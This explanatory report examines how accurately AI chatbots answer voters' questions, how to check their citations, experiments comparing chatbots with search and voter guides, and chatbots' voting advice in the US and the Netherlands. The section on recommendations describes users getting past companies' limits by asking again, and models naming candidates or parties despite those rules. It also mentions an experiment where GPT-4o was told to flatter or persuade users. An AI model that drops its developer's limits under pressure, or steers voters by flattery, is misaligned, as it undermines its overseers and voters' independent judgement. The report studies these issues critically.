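The kind of site an answer cites is only a little more useful for judging its accuracy. In Oumi's test, Google's AI Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time when they were accurate and 7% when they were not. A reader who distrusted every answer with a Facebook link would reject many correct answers and miss most of the wrong ones. Official sites are still the best place to confirm a voting rule, but a link to one is weak evidence until someone checks the page against the answer, because the page may cover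 another year or an exception that doesn't apply to the voter.

Whether the cited page supports the claim is a more useful signal of accuracy. Webb's figures imply that cited sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct answers and about half of those in wrong answers. An unsupported claim was about twice as likely as a supported one to come from a wrong answer (roughly 12% versus 6%). Still, most unsupported claims appeared in answers that got the main question right.

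De la Fuente and colleagues found that the absence of links is a stronger warning. This is probably because it means the chatbot has not searched. Searching seems to improve accuracy, even when the citations are poor. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company told The New York Times that AI Overviews, which draw on its search engine, do better than Gemini alone. A voter therefore has good reason to prefer an answer based on a search, but has to open the links to check whether the sources support it.

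## How can a voter check an answer by following its links?

Even a fairly accurate chatbot will often get something wrong in a long answer. If an answer makes twelve independent claims and each is 97% likely to be right, the chance that all twelve are right is 69% (0.97¹²). Errors tend to cluster in certain answers, so the true chance is probably somewhat higher, but a voter can't tell in advance which answers have the errors.

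The voter can limit checking to the claims where an error could prevent them from voting. Suppose these are three of the twelve: the registration deadline, the accepted forms of identification and the polling place. The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is about 9% (1 − 0.97³). Checking them on official pages takes a few minutes and removes most of that risk. The other nine claims still have a 24% chance of containing an error, but it wouldn't prevent the voter from casting a ballot.

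### A checking procedure

1. Split the answer into single claims. "You can vote by post if you apply by 27 October and return the ballot by election day" makes three claims, and a cited page may support only one of them.
2. Begin with the claims whose error would cost a vote, such as deadlines, identification rules and where to go. A mistake about a candidate's previous career can wait.
3. Open the link and find the sentence that supports the claim. Searching the page for the date or name is usually quickest. If no sentence supports the claim, the voter should treat it as unconfirmed.
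4. Check the page's date, the election it covers and the jurisdiction. Nearly 40 state voting laws took effect for the first time in the 2026 midterms, according to PBS News' *Many GOP states have imposed voting rules mirroring Trump's midterm proposals* (2026), so a page that was accurate in 2024 could be wrong two years later.
5. Trace the claim to whoever is responsible for the fact. For a deadline, that is the election office. For a position, it is the roll-call record, the party platform or the candidate's own statement. News stories and voter guides copy from these sources, and a copy can lose a condition or go out of date.
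6. Look up an unfamiliar site elsewhere before trusting it. A site's owner controls everything on the site, including the "About" page, but not what other people write about it.

The last step is usually called lateral reading. Nieman Lab describes it as searching "horizontally", which means opening new tabs to look for confirmation or debunking instead of scrolling further down the page.

The linked page can also be wrong. ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for Burke County, Georgia, and the page it linked to contained the same error, so a voter who stopped at step 3 would have found the answer confirmed. The site's owner told Schaul and Duncan, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." Checking an official district map would have exposed the mistake.

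### A deadline: postal ballots in Ohio

Chatbots did badly on Ohio's rules in the test by de la Fuente and colleagues. Suppose a voter in Columbus asks a chatbot in October 2026 when a postal ballot must arrive. The chatbot answers that Ohio counts ballots postmarked by the day before the election if they arrive within four days after it. This answer is invented, but the pages below are real.

The voter first opens a page from VOTE411, the League of Women Voters' election guide, and finds a sentence that matches the answer exactly. But the page is an outdated copy. It lists a special election on 5 August 2025 as the next one, and further down it gives the next election date as 5 November 2024. These dates reveal the problem, which looking up the publisher would not have done, because the League is a well-established organisation. The newer version of the page gives a different deadline, 7:30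 p.m. on election day.

The next link leads to a US government page about Ohio, run by the Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP). According to its heading, the page is for service members, their families and citizens overseas, who have a later deadline than other Ohio voters. The page lists dates for November 2026, and a note beneath the table of deadlines also allows mailed ballots to arrive up to four days after the election. A voter who jumps straight to that note could easily miss the heading, and the page would then seem to confirm the chatbot's answer.

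A recent news story could also mislead the voter. Trau (2026), in *Supreme Court rules mail-in ballots can still count*, reported in June that the US Supreme Court had allowed ballots to count even if they arrive after the polls close. The story is about the right year and has Ohio in its headline, but the ruling left Ohio's stricter deadline in place.

The Franklin County Board of Elections, which is responsible for elections in Columbus, settles the question. Its page *Absentee and Early Voting* gives 7:30 p.m. on election day as the deadline for absentee ballots to arrive, and cites Senate Bill 293 as the reason. Governor Mike DeWine signed the bill, which exempts military and overseas ballots, on 19 December 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Ohio Gov. Mike DeWine signs bill requiring absentee ballots to be received*). Ohio allowed ten extra days as recently as 2022 and four in 2024 (Evans, 2025, *Ohio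 lawmakers send new Election Day deadline for absentee ballots*). Pages written within about four years of each other can therefore give three different deadlines, each correct when written.

This voter could have lost their vote by relying on the old rule. Marshall and Huntsman (2026) reported in *More than 1,500 mail-in ballots tossed in first election* that boards rejected more than 1,500 late postal ballots in Ohio's May 2026 primary, the first election without the extra days. Some of those voters may have known the deadline but had their ballots delayed in the post, and nothing suggests that chatbots caused the delays. Still, Tobias (2026) reported in *Still have your Ohio mail ballot?* that hundreds of thousands of Ohioans had yet to return their ballots five days before the November election. A voter who discovered the mistake on election day could still have used the drop box outside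 the Franklin County board's office.

### A position: tax credits in the Ohio Senate race

Checking a candidate's position takes more judgement. In Ohio's 2026 special election for the US Senate, the Democrat Sherrod Brown challenged the Republican senator Jon Husted. Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*, reports that Brown led 48.5% to 46.6% when CNN projected the result. One issue was whether Congress should extend enhanced tax credits that reduced the price of health insurance under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

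Suppose a chatbot answers that Husted voted nine times against extending the credits, and gives two links. The first leads to *Jon Husted’s Votes Are Driving Up Health Care Costs Across Ohio* (2025), a page headed "FACT CHECK" and dated 17 November 2025, which puts the number at eight. The page was published by the Ohio Democratic Party and attacks Husted, who is Brown's opponent. The second leads to a local news report, *Brown criticizes Husted health care votes at Toledo meeting*, which puts the number at nine and quotes a statement from Brown's campaign that Husted had voted "to jack up premiums". Both pages rely heavily on Husted's opponents, so they are weaker confirmation than two independent sources would be.

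The roll-call record provides firmer evidence. The Congressional Record (2025) for 11 December lists Husted as voting against advancing a three-year extension of the credits and for advancing a Republican alternative. Both motions failed. The extension received 51 of the 60 votes it needed, including four from Republicans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Enhanced ACA Credits Poised to End After Senate Votes* (2025). The Republican plan would have let the credits end and partly replaced them with tax-advantaged health accounts.

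A voter can confirm only one of the nine votes from one day's record. The December vote may explain why the count rose from eight to nine, but to verify the total, the voter would have to find the other roll calls and read what each motion would have done.

Husted's press releases describe his own proposal to extend the credits, which the roll call leaves out. On 9 December, Sen. Jon Husted's office (2025), in *Husted introduces plan to make health care more affordable*, announced a bill to extend them for two years. The bill set a minimum payment of $5 a month, limited eligibility to US citizens and capped household income at 600% of the federal poverty level ($192,000 a year for a family of four). The next day he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Democrats objected, according to a second release, *Husted bill to extend ACA premium tax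 credits* (2025).

A fairer answer would be that Husted voted against advancing a three-year extension and proposed a two-year extension with conditions. The chatbot's answer would leave many voters thinking that he opposed any extension. An answer that said only that Democrats had blocked Husted's extension would mislead them in the other direction, and it too could cite a real page. The press releases are good evidence of Husted's public position but much weaker evidence of how hard he tried to pass an extension. A voter may reasonably give little weight to a bill he introduced two days before the main vote.

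### What links cannot reveal

Following links lets a voter check only what an answer includes. Every link can support an answer that leaves out a candidate, as most of ChatGPT's answers about governors' races did in the States United Democracy Center's test.

The best way to check an answer is to compare it with an official sample ballot for the voter's address, which usually comes from the county or state election office. The voter can use it to spot invented races and candidates from the wrong district. Before candidate filing closes, the voter can only consult the election office's current list and check again later.

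One-sided selection is harder to spot because every fact in an answer can be true. Brown blamed rising electricity bills on House Bill 6, a 2019 Ohio law that Husted had supported. A voter who followed a link about Husted's support would find that he did support the law. But Abernethy (2026), in *Sherrod Brown blames HB 6 for electric bill spike*, rated Brown's claim half true because experts considered the law only one factor and attributed the increase mainly to the rising cost of supplying power.

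Comparing both candidates on the same question makes such gaps easier to see. On abortion, Guides.vote's *Ohio Senate Guide 2026* (2026) summarises Brown's position as "Legal" and Husted's as "Ban", with supporting evidence for each. The evidence for Husted includes a bill against federal funding for abortion, opposition to Ohio's abortion-rights amendment and support for overturning Roe v. Wade. These show that he opposed abortion rights, but none is a vote for a general ban. A voter who cares about the difference should read the evidence as well as the one-word summary, and look at each candidate's own site.

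An official page that omits an exception can mislead even a careful voter. The Franklin County Board of Elections page applies the 7:30 p.m. deadline to "all absentee ballots", although the law exempts military and overseas voters. A soldier stationed abroad could trace the rule to the responsible office, find a sentence that clearly supports it and still get the wrong deadline for their own ballot. Voters can guard against this by looking for official guidance on their own circumstances, such as living abroad, having a disability or having recently moved. If the pages appear to conflict, the voter can call the county election office and describe the situation.

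### Asking a second chatbot

Asking another chatbot the same question takes less effort than opening links. If the two answers conflict, the voter knows that at least one is wrong. The voter learns less if they agree, because chatbots are trained on much of the same text and often retrieve the same pages, so they tend to share errors.

In an extreme example from the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, five of six models gave an outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature in Arizona. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, ten would have agreed on the outdated deadline and five would have disagreed, so none would have agreed on the correct one.

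Even a moderate overlap in errors makes agreement much less useful. Suppose two chatbots each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is then

0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.2%

Now suppose the second chatbot is also wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, while its overall error rate stays at 10%. Both are now right in 85% of cases and wrong in 5%, so the share becomes

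0.05 / (0.85 + 0.05) = 5.6%

Asking a second chatbot would cut the risk of error by less than half. Opening one page from the election office would usually reduce it more. If the second chatbot links to such a page, the page is more useful than the rest of its answer.

### How often people check

Companies partly rely on users to check answers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Schaul and Duncan that ChatGPT search shows its sources so that people can judge how reliable they are. Most of the voter guides in that test also carried a warning or directed voters to an official lookup tool, but these often came below a long, partly wrong answer. ChatGPT and Claude add a separate link to a trusted partner's site below many election answers, so voters can check them more quickly.

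Few people seem to follow the links in AI answers. Lieb analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. Of these searches, 18% produced an AI summary, and users clicked a link in the summary in just 1% of visits to those results pages.

| What users did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

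The comparison does not prove that summaries caused people to click less. Google produced summaries for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of one- or two-word searches, and people who type a full question may want only a short answer. Pew reconstructed the pages by repeating the searches in April and collected at most three source links from each summary, so it probably missed some clicks. The searches also covered every subject, and voters may be more careful about a ballot deadline than about a recipe. But even if the click rate were several times higher for elections, most people would still not open a source.

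Links can also make people trust an answer more without giving them a good reason to. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed participants a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

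Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed weak sources, but participants chose whether to check, and the more sceptical ones may have been more likely to do so. The effect of opening citations is therefore less well established than the effect of adding them.

Searching the web to check a claim can also backfire. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge recently published news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that 3,006 people took part and that those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people would believe a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it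 after being encouraged to search. Four repeats of the experiment gave consistent results.

The effect appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality information. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but their evidence of the same effect for true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. The experiments predate Google's AI Overviews and used fresh news stories, which reliable sources may not have covered yet. A registration deadline is different because an official page gives the answer. Searching is probably more likely to mislead a voter about a rumour concerning a candidate in the last days of a campaign, or about a local race in a data void.

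Aslett and colleagues call for media literacy programmes to use strategies that researchers have tested. The procedure above is based on the ways chatbots and their sources fail, but no published trial seems to have tested it with voters who use chatbots. It is safest for questions about voting rules, because a voter can go straight to the election office instead of choosing among search results. If a last-minute accusation has no trustworthy source on either side, the voter may have to leave it unresolved.

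## Do voters learn more from a chatbot than from search or a voter guide?

A chatbot that gets some answers wrong can still inform voters better than a hurried web search or an official guide that few people read to the end. Researchers can measure the difference with randomised experiments, in which they assign similar groups to different sources and then ask everyone the same questions.

### Chatbots against web search

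Luettgau and colleagues followed their survey of British voters with an experiment in which 1,147 UK residents researched political topics using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Before and after, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person researched two of the four topics, picked at random. The researchers used ratings on the other two to measure how much answers changed without research.

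Doing research made people better informed. It raised the odds of a higher rating for a true statement, relative to a false one, by an estimated 30% (0.26 on a log-odds scale). The gain was 0.02 larger on that scale with a chatbot than with a search engine, which is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

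Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search work equally well, which is a little stronger than their data support. They decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they point out that their interval contains this whole range. The usual test of equivalence requires the interval to fit inside the negligible range, but theirs is more than twice as wide. The true difference could favour search by as much as a third of the average gain, or chatbots by as much as half of it.

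The answer key also had faults. It counted "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables" as true, but renewables supply about half of the UK's electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy. A participant who learned the difference would have lost marks. Since both groups saw the same statements, such faults probably added more noise than bias to the comparison.

In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to flatter users or to persuade them of a randomly chosen position. Neither version changed belief in true and false statements more than ordinary GPT-4o did. But the persuasive version was told to use only accurate information, so this result is weak evidence about chatbots that mislead people. In the main experiment, doing research also moved participants' opinions towards progressive positions, by about the same amount with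 a chatbot as with a search engine.

These chatbots could not search the web, and the researchers say the search condition did not include AI. A voter in 2026 will often use a chatbot that searches the web or a search engine that writes summaries, so chatbots and search engines are now harder to tell apart.

Evidence from the United States is similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two nationally representative experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which they assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, and about as much as Google users. However, Jaidka and Furniturewala conclude in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that searching through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

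### BallotBot against California's voter guide

California's official voter guide for November 2024 was 144 pages long. *BallotBot*, a 2025 discussion paper by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested whether a chatbot that answers from the guide helps people more than the guide itself. They recruited 1,463 California voters in October 2024 and assigned each to one of three ballot measures: a higher minimum wage (Proposition 32), wider powers for rent control (33) or tougher penalties for some drug and theft offences (36). Half received the guide's pages on their measure, and the other half received the chatbot, also called BallotBot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

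Participants then answered five multiple-choice questions with their source open, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. The answers to two basic questions were in the first page or two of the guide's section. The answers to three in-depth questions, such as what share of Californians already live in places with local rent control, came later in the section. A week later, participants answered three more questions without the source, and after election day they reported whether and how they had voted.

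In the table, the BallotBot column adds the estimated effect to the guide group's average.

| Outcome | Guide | BallotBot | Difference, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions correct | 82.1% | 81.2% | −0.9 ± 2.9 points |
| In-depth questions correct | 75.7% | 89.4% | +13.7 ± 2.5 points |
| Time per basic question | 52.6 s | 58.1 s | +5.5 ± 3.9 s |
| Time per in-depth question | 67.6 s | 60.8 s | −6.9 ± 4.2 s |
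| Overconfidence, in-depth questions | 24.8% | 11.2% | −13.6 ± 3.1 points |
| Correct a week later, without the source | 66.2% | 65.9% | −0.3 ± 3.3 points |
| Voted on the measure (self-reported) | 85.0% | 84.3% | −0.7 ± 4.5 points |

BallotBot cut the error rate on in-depth questions by more than half, from 24.3% to 10.6%, and this effect is precisely measured. The time saved on those questions is less certain. When Ash and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the times, which gives less weight to very slow answers, the saving was small and no longer statistically significant.

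Ash and colleagues count participants as overconfident when they are highly certain of a wrong answer, and they conclude that BallotBot made people better judges of their own performance. A simpler explanation is that BallotBot users had fewer wrong answers to be certain about. The error rate fell by 56% and overconfidence by 55%, so BallotBot users may have been just as likely as guide readers to feel certain about their mistakes. The published figures don't quite settle this, because the guide group's overconfidence is slightly higher than its error rate, which should be impossible if both are shares of all answers.

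The quiz also measured people's ability to look things up more than what they learned. Of the 6,805 messages participants sent BallotBot, 35% were quiz questions pasted in directly. People can copy a question and its answer without remembering either, which may explain why the two groups scored the same a week later. Ash and colleagues describe the earlier benefit as fading, but they didn't test memory on the first day, so the BallotBot group may never have remembered more. The experiment also had no group that saw neither source, so it can't show whether either one taught people anything that lasted.

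BallotBot seemed to hold people's attention. Its users spent 44 seconds looking for the answer to a question of their own, compared with 25 seconds for guide readers, though they were no more likely to report finding it. Some of the extra time must have been spent typing and waiting. At the end, 11.6% of BallotBot users clicked through to information on another ballot measure, compared with 6.8% of guide readers. BallotBot may also have made finding information seem easier to people with less education. Among participants who had seen their quiz score, those without college education asked for 12 cents less to answer another question if they had BallotBot. But that comparison is based on 123 people, and participants who had not seen their score showed no such effect.

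The experiment can't rule out sizeable effects on how people voted. BallotBot users were 1 percentage point more likely to vote yes on Proposition 32 and 9 points more likely on Propositions 33 and 36, with margins of error of 11 to 13 points. Ash and colleagues had planned for 2,400 participants when they registered the trial, but only 913 people answered the final survey. Proposition 32 failed 51% to 49%, so an effect much too small for this experiment to detect could decide a close vote if enough people used such a tool.

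### What a restricted chatbot gives up

BallotBot avoided many of the failures of general chatbots because it searched only the voter guide. If the passages it found didn't contain the answer, BallotBot replied that the information wasn't available and suggested another query.

This happened 746 times, or in 11% of all exchanges. "Not available" is safer for voters than an invented answer, but they still have to look elsewhere. A guide with four or five pages on each measure cannot cover everything people want to know, such as how a similar law worked in another state. A chatbot restricted to the guide would also miss anything that happened after publication, such as a court ruling or a new endorsement.

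Vetted documents are not always neutral. California's voter guide prints arguments by supporters and opponents of each ballot measure, and party manifestos describe the parties as they wish to appear. A chatbot that draws only on manifestos can report what a party promises but not whether the party kept its last promises.

Even when its search is restricted, the model can still fill a gap from its training or draw a wrong inference from a good passage. An example is Wahl.Chat, which five students built, according to the Technical University of Munich's page *Wahl.chat*. It worked from party documents, yet a quarter of its answers differed from the parties' own replies in the test by Dormuth and colleagues. Wahl.Chat can also add context from the web through the search service Perplexity, which makes it more current but brings back some of the risks of open search.

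A restricted chatbot can still teach people where parties stand. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues, with nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 who identified with no party. The chatbot drew on party platforms, speeches and voter guides, and adapted the conversation to each person's priorities. Participants' knowledge of party positions rose about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and about 4 points on others. Their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. Macdonald doesn't describe the comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using the chatbot rather than from receiving the information.

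### A guide built on Ballotpedia data

During the 2024 US election, a Stanford team tested a chatbot that used data from Ballotpedia. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the preregistered experiment involved 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. One group used the chatbot, and the other used whatever source of election information they preferred.

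Chatbot users rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less partisan animosity, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the change in animosity as more positive feelings towards supporters of the opposing party.

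Neither summary gives effect sizes, and with this many participants a very small effect could be statistically significant. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations would meet the usual threshold. The results are best treated as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

Letting the comparison group choose a source makes the experiment more realistic than assigning everyone in it a voter guide, but it also makes the results harder to explain. Some people's preferred source may have been a partisan news site or a social media feed. The chatbot group could have ended up less hostile to the other party because they spent that time away from partisan material. An ordinary web page with the same Ballotpedia data might have had the same effect.

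The closer match between preferences and candidates is the most interesting result because it concerns what people did with the information. The chatbot may have helped voters find candidates who agreed with them, or some voters may have kept their candidate and changed their stated views on policy. Whether the second explanation is possible depends on when the researchers asked about those views. Participants also made these choices in a survey and could have voted differently.

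### Tools offered in 2026

The Stanford team is now working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose free assistant answers questions about a voter's own ballot. In a press release, *Ballotpedia Names VoteMate Official AI Partner* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), Ballotpedia and VoteMate promise help with every contest from president to local judge, using Ballotpedia's candidate biographies, voting records and policy positions. VoteMate also uses data from Democracy Works and Congress.gov, and it has broader coverage than BallotBot had.

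Vote Smart, which has collected information on American politicians for 34 years, offers a chatbot named Civic Sage. According to BriefGlance's *Can AI Be Nonpartisan?*, the chatbot provides biographies, voting records, public statements, campaign finances, interest groups' ratings, and candidates' answers to Vote Smart's questionnaire. These records are particularly useful for checking what an officeholder has done, but less useful for assessing a newcomer.

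Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either tool's accuracy. Stanford Impact Labs plans to compare VoteMate with leading general chatbots on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of question each will answer. It also plans an experiment on what voters learn from VoteMate. The team includes VoteMate's chief executive and a Ballotpedia director, so these tests will not be fully independent.

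### Trusting an answer and knowing more

Stanford Impact Labs reports no results from a test of knowledge. Participants judged the chatbot accurate, but they had no correct answers to check it against. People seem quite ready to rate chatbots highly. In the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 87% of those who had used a chatbot for political information and had a view on its accuracy found it accurate. Such impressions can be unreliable, as Ding and colleagues showed when they found that even random citations increased trust in an answer.

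Feeling better informed is weak evidence of learning. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) asked users of an experimental German voting-advice chatbot whether they had gained more understanding of the political landscape. The median answer was 5 on a seven-point scale. People who used chatbots every day had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain than those who rarely or never used them, and people with a positive attitude towards AI also reported larger gains. Regular users may have learned more because they asked better questions, but enthusiasm for AI would also lead them to report larger gains.

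BallotBot's users, by contrast, answered many more in-depth questions correctly than guide readers did, but were about equally confident on average. Measuring only confidence would have missed this gain in accuracy, which was the largest effect in the experiment.

### From experiments to ordinary use

Participants in these experiments looked up information because researchers asked them to. Ash and colleagues paid people for correct answers about a ballot measure they had assigned, and when they let people keep using the source for free over the following week, only about one in seven did. Outside an experiment, the voters who would gain most may never open the chatbot, and those who do may ask about one candidate and stop after the first answer.

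Real conversations also involve tasks that a quiz doesn't test. In the chat logs that Zu classified, people mostly used AI for practical help with politics. Seeking information, writing and working through documents accounted for 89.5% of users' political messages. An experiment on facts about immigration can't show whether voters learn anything about politics while getting help with, for example, a letter to a housing office.

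*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, but not the effect of what the chatbot and the user then discuss. Users steer their own conversations, so if those who ask follow-up questions learn more, the follow-ups may have helped, or those users may have been more curious to begin with. The same problem affects Ash and colleagues' finding that people who returned to BallotBot during the week scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than those who did not.

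The participants were also not typical of voters. Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Just over half of the British participants were 35 or younger, and fewer than 3% were over 65. In the BallotBot experiment, 54% were Democrats and 17% Republicans, and about 80% had been to college. Older people and those who have never used a chatbot might do worse with one, or they might benefit more because they find official guides harder to use.

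Researchers can check whether survey results hold in ordinary use by running an experiment inside a tool that people already use. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* did this during the 2024 UK general election, combining a survey experiment on a voting advice application with a field experiment inside a real one, whose users had come of their own accord. It found lasting gains in people's knowledge of how close they were to each party, and shifts in party preference towards the advice they received. A similar trial inside a chatbot that voters already use would be far better evidence than another quiz given to paid participants, but the company that runs the chatbot would have to cooperate.

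## What do chatbots say when asked whom to vote for?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot before California's June 2026 primary and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but when she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help voting strategically, it linked to voter guides and described each race. In the mayoral race, Taylor wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who for a time looked likely to advance to the two-candidate general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

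Bass and Raman advanced and Pratt did not, but that doesn't show that the advice was good. When the top two candidates advance, the best way to keep a third one out is to vote for whichever rival is more likely to finish behind that candidate. If Bass was safely ahead, Taylor would have done more to stop Pratt by voting for Raman. The right advice therefore depended on a forecast of the race as well as on Taylor's politics.

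Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, had a similar experience with ChatGPT. It didn't readily answer when he asked which candidate was the most libertarian, so he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Johnson told the newspaper he wasn't sure everything in the answer was correct.

Some voters give the chatbot much more information. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, the blog's author describes telling Claude about his political outlook and favourite political writers, then asking for each candidate's policies and endorsements, the main differences between them, and advice. He argues that AI makes researching local races so much faster that people who never bothered might start. A Baltimore voter told The New York Times that his research took an hour with Claude, down from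 about 20 hours at the previous election, though faster research does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

### What the companies permit

Atkinson and Saproza note that, for the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates "even when asked explicitly". Anthropic is less specific and says it wants Claude's answers to help users "reach their own conclusions" instead of steering them towards a viewpoint. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Google trains Gemini to avoid political questions that could expose a bias.

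Users can often get past these limits by asking again. Atkinson and Saproza call the limits "soft censorship", meaning that developers discourage an answer without blocking it. The models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. The day before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates. Answers can also vary by user. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying this variation said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

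A stricter rule would be hard to write. "Which candidate is the most libertarian?" is a question about candidates' positions, but for a libertarian the answer is also a recommendation. A chatbot that refused all such questions would withhold much of what voters legitimately want to know. It would be easier to write a rule that forbids chatbots from naming a favourite when the user has given no preferences.

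### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk, which subjects them to stricter rules, according to the Dutch interior minister's written answers to a member of parliament (Bikker and Heerma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*). High-risk systems remain legal. In October 2025, *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reported that the rules were due to take effect in August 2026 and that researchers thought they could cover chatbots that give voting advice. The law is a better fit for a website whose only purpose is to recommend a party than for a general chatbot that names one when a user insists.

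The Dutch exchange followed complaints about AI voting aids for the March 2026 municipal elections, most of them about keus.nl, a site built on Claude. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), an internal note that the ministry made public, describes reports that such tools showed nonexistent parties and asked about matters outside a council's control. The creator of keus.nl took it offline, saying on the site that the experiment had been interesting but still had too many flaws.

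The minister told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. The government was still drafting the law that would set up national supervision under the AI Act. It had also stayed out of voting aids altogether to remain neutral in elections. Regulating them neutrally would be difficult, because a ministry that approved or banned such tools would be judging products that recommend its own minister's party or that party's rivals.

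### The Dutch test of October 2025

The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's supervision of AI, tested chatbots' voting advice before the general election of 29 October 2025. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that it gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and asked which party each voter should choose. It compared the answers with those of two established voting advice applications (VAAs), StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

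Four chatbots put either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour, first in over 56% of cases, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%, so if all four received the same number of voter profiles, the other three averaged about 48%. The chatbots put D66, VVD, SP and PvdD first much less often. They almost never chose BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK, even when a profile exactly matched the party's views.

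Each of the fifteen parties with seats had the same number of profiles, so the profiles did not reflect the electorate. If the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, the two favoured parties would have come first in 2/15 of cases, or 13%. The Star's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, puts the two parties at 20% and 16% in the polls. The chatbots therefore over-recommended them by much more than a comparison with those figures would indicate.

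Because each test profile is typical of one party, there is a fairly clear right answer, and a chatbot that almost never recommends the CDA to voters with the CDA's views is doing the job badly. The test is less informative about how many real voters would get poor advice, since they hold more mixed views and seldom present them as a list of positions. The harm from a wrong recommendation also depends on which party the chatbot names. A voter who agrees with two similar parties on nearly everything loses little if the chatbot picks the second-best match.

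Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots may fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. He also suggested that a well-known party on the voter's side of the spectrum may be a "safe choice" for a system that predicts likely text. This could explain the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA results. It explains less well why chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

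The authority studied AI voting aids again before the municipal elections. On 12 March 2026, it warned that chatbots ignored local parties, according to a headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page.

### How concentrated was the advice?

Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) quotes the authority's description of the chatbots' picture of politics as "highly distorted and polarised". Political scientists have a standard way to measure one part of that distortion, the concentration on a few parties. The effective number of parties is

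*N* = 1 / Σ *sᵢ*²

where *sᵢ* is party *i*'s share of the votes or, here, of the recommendations. If ten parties each have 10%, *N* is 10. If one party has 90% and another 10%, *N* is only 1.2, because the small party hardly counts.

The Dutch profiles were divided equally among 15 parties, so their effective number of parties, *N*, was 15. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that 30% of the recommendations went to the PVV and 25% to GroenLinks-PvdA. The other 13 parties shared the remaining 45%. These figures are enough to set limits on *N* for the recommendations.

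- If the 13 parties had equal shares, *N* would be 1 / (0.30² + 0.25² + 13 × 0.0346²), or about 5.9.
- If one of them had 25% and another had 20%, *N* would be 1 / (0.30² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.20²), or about 3.9.
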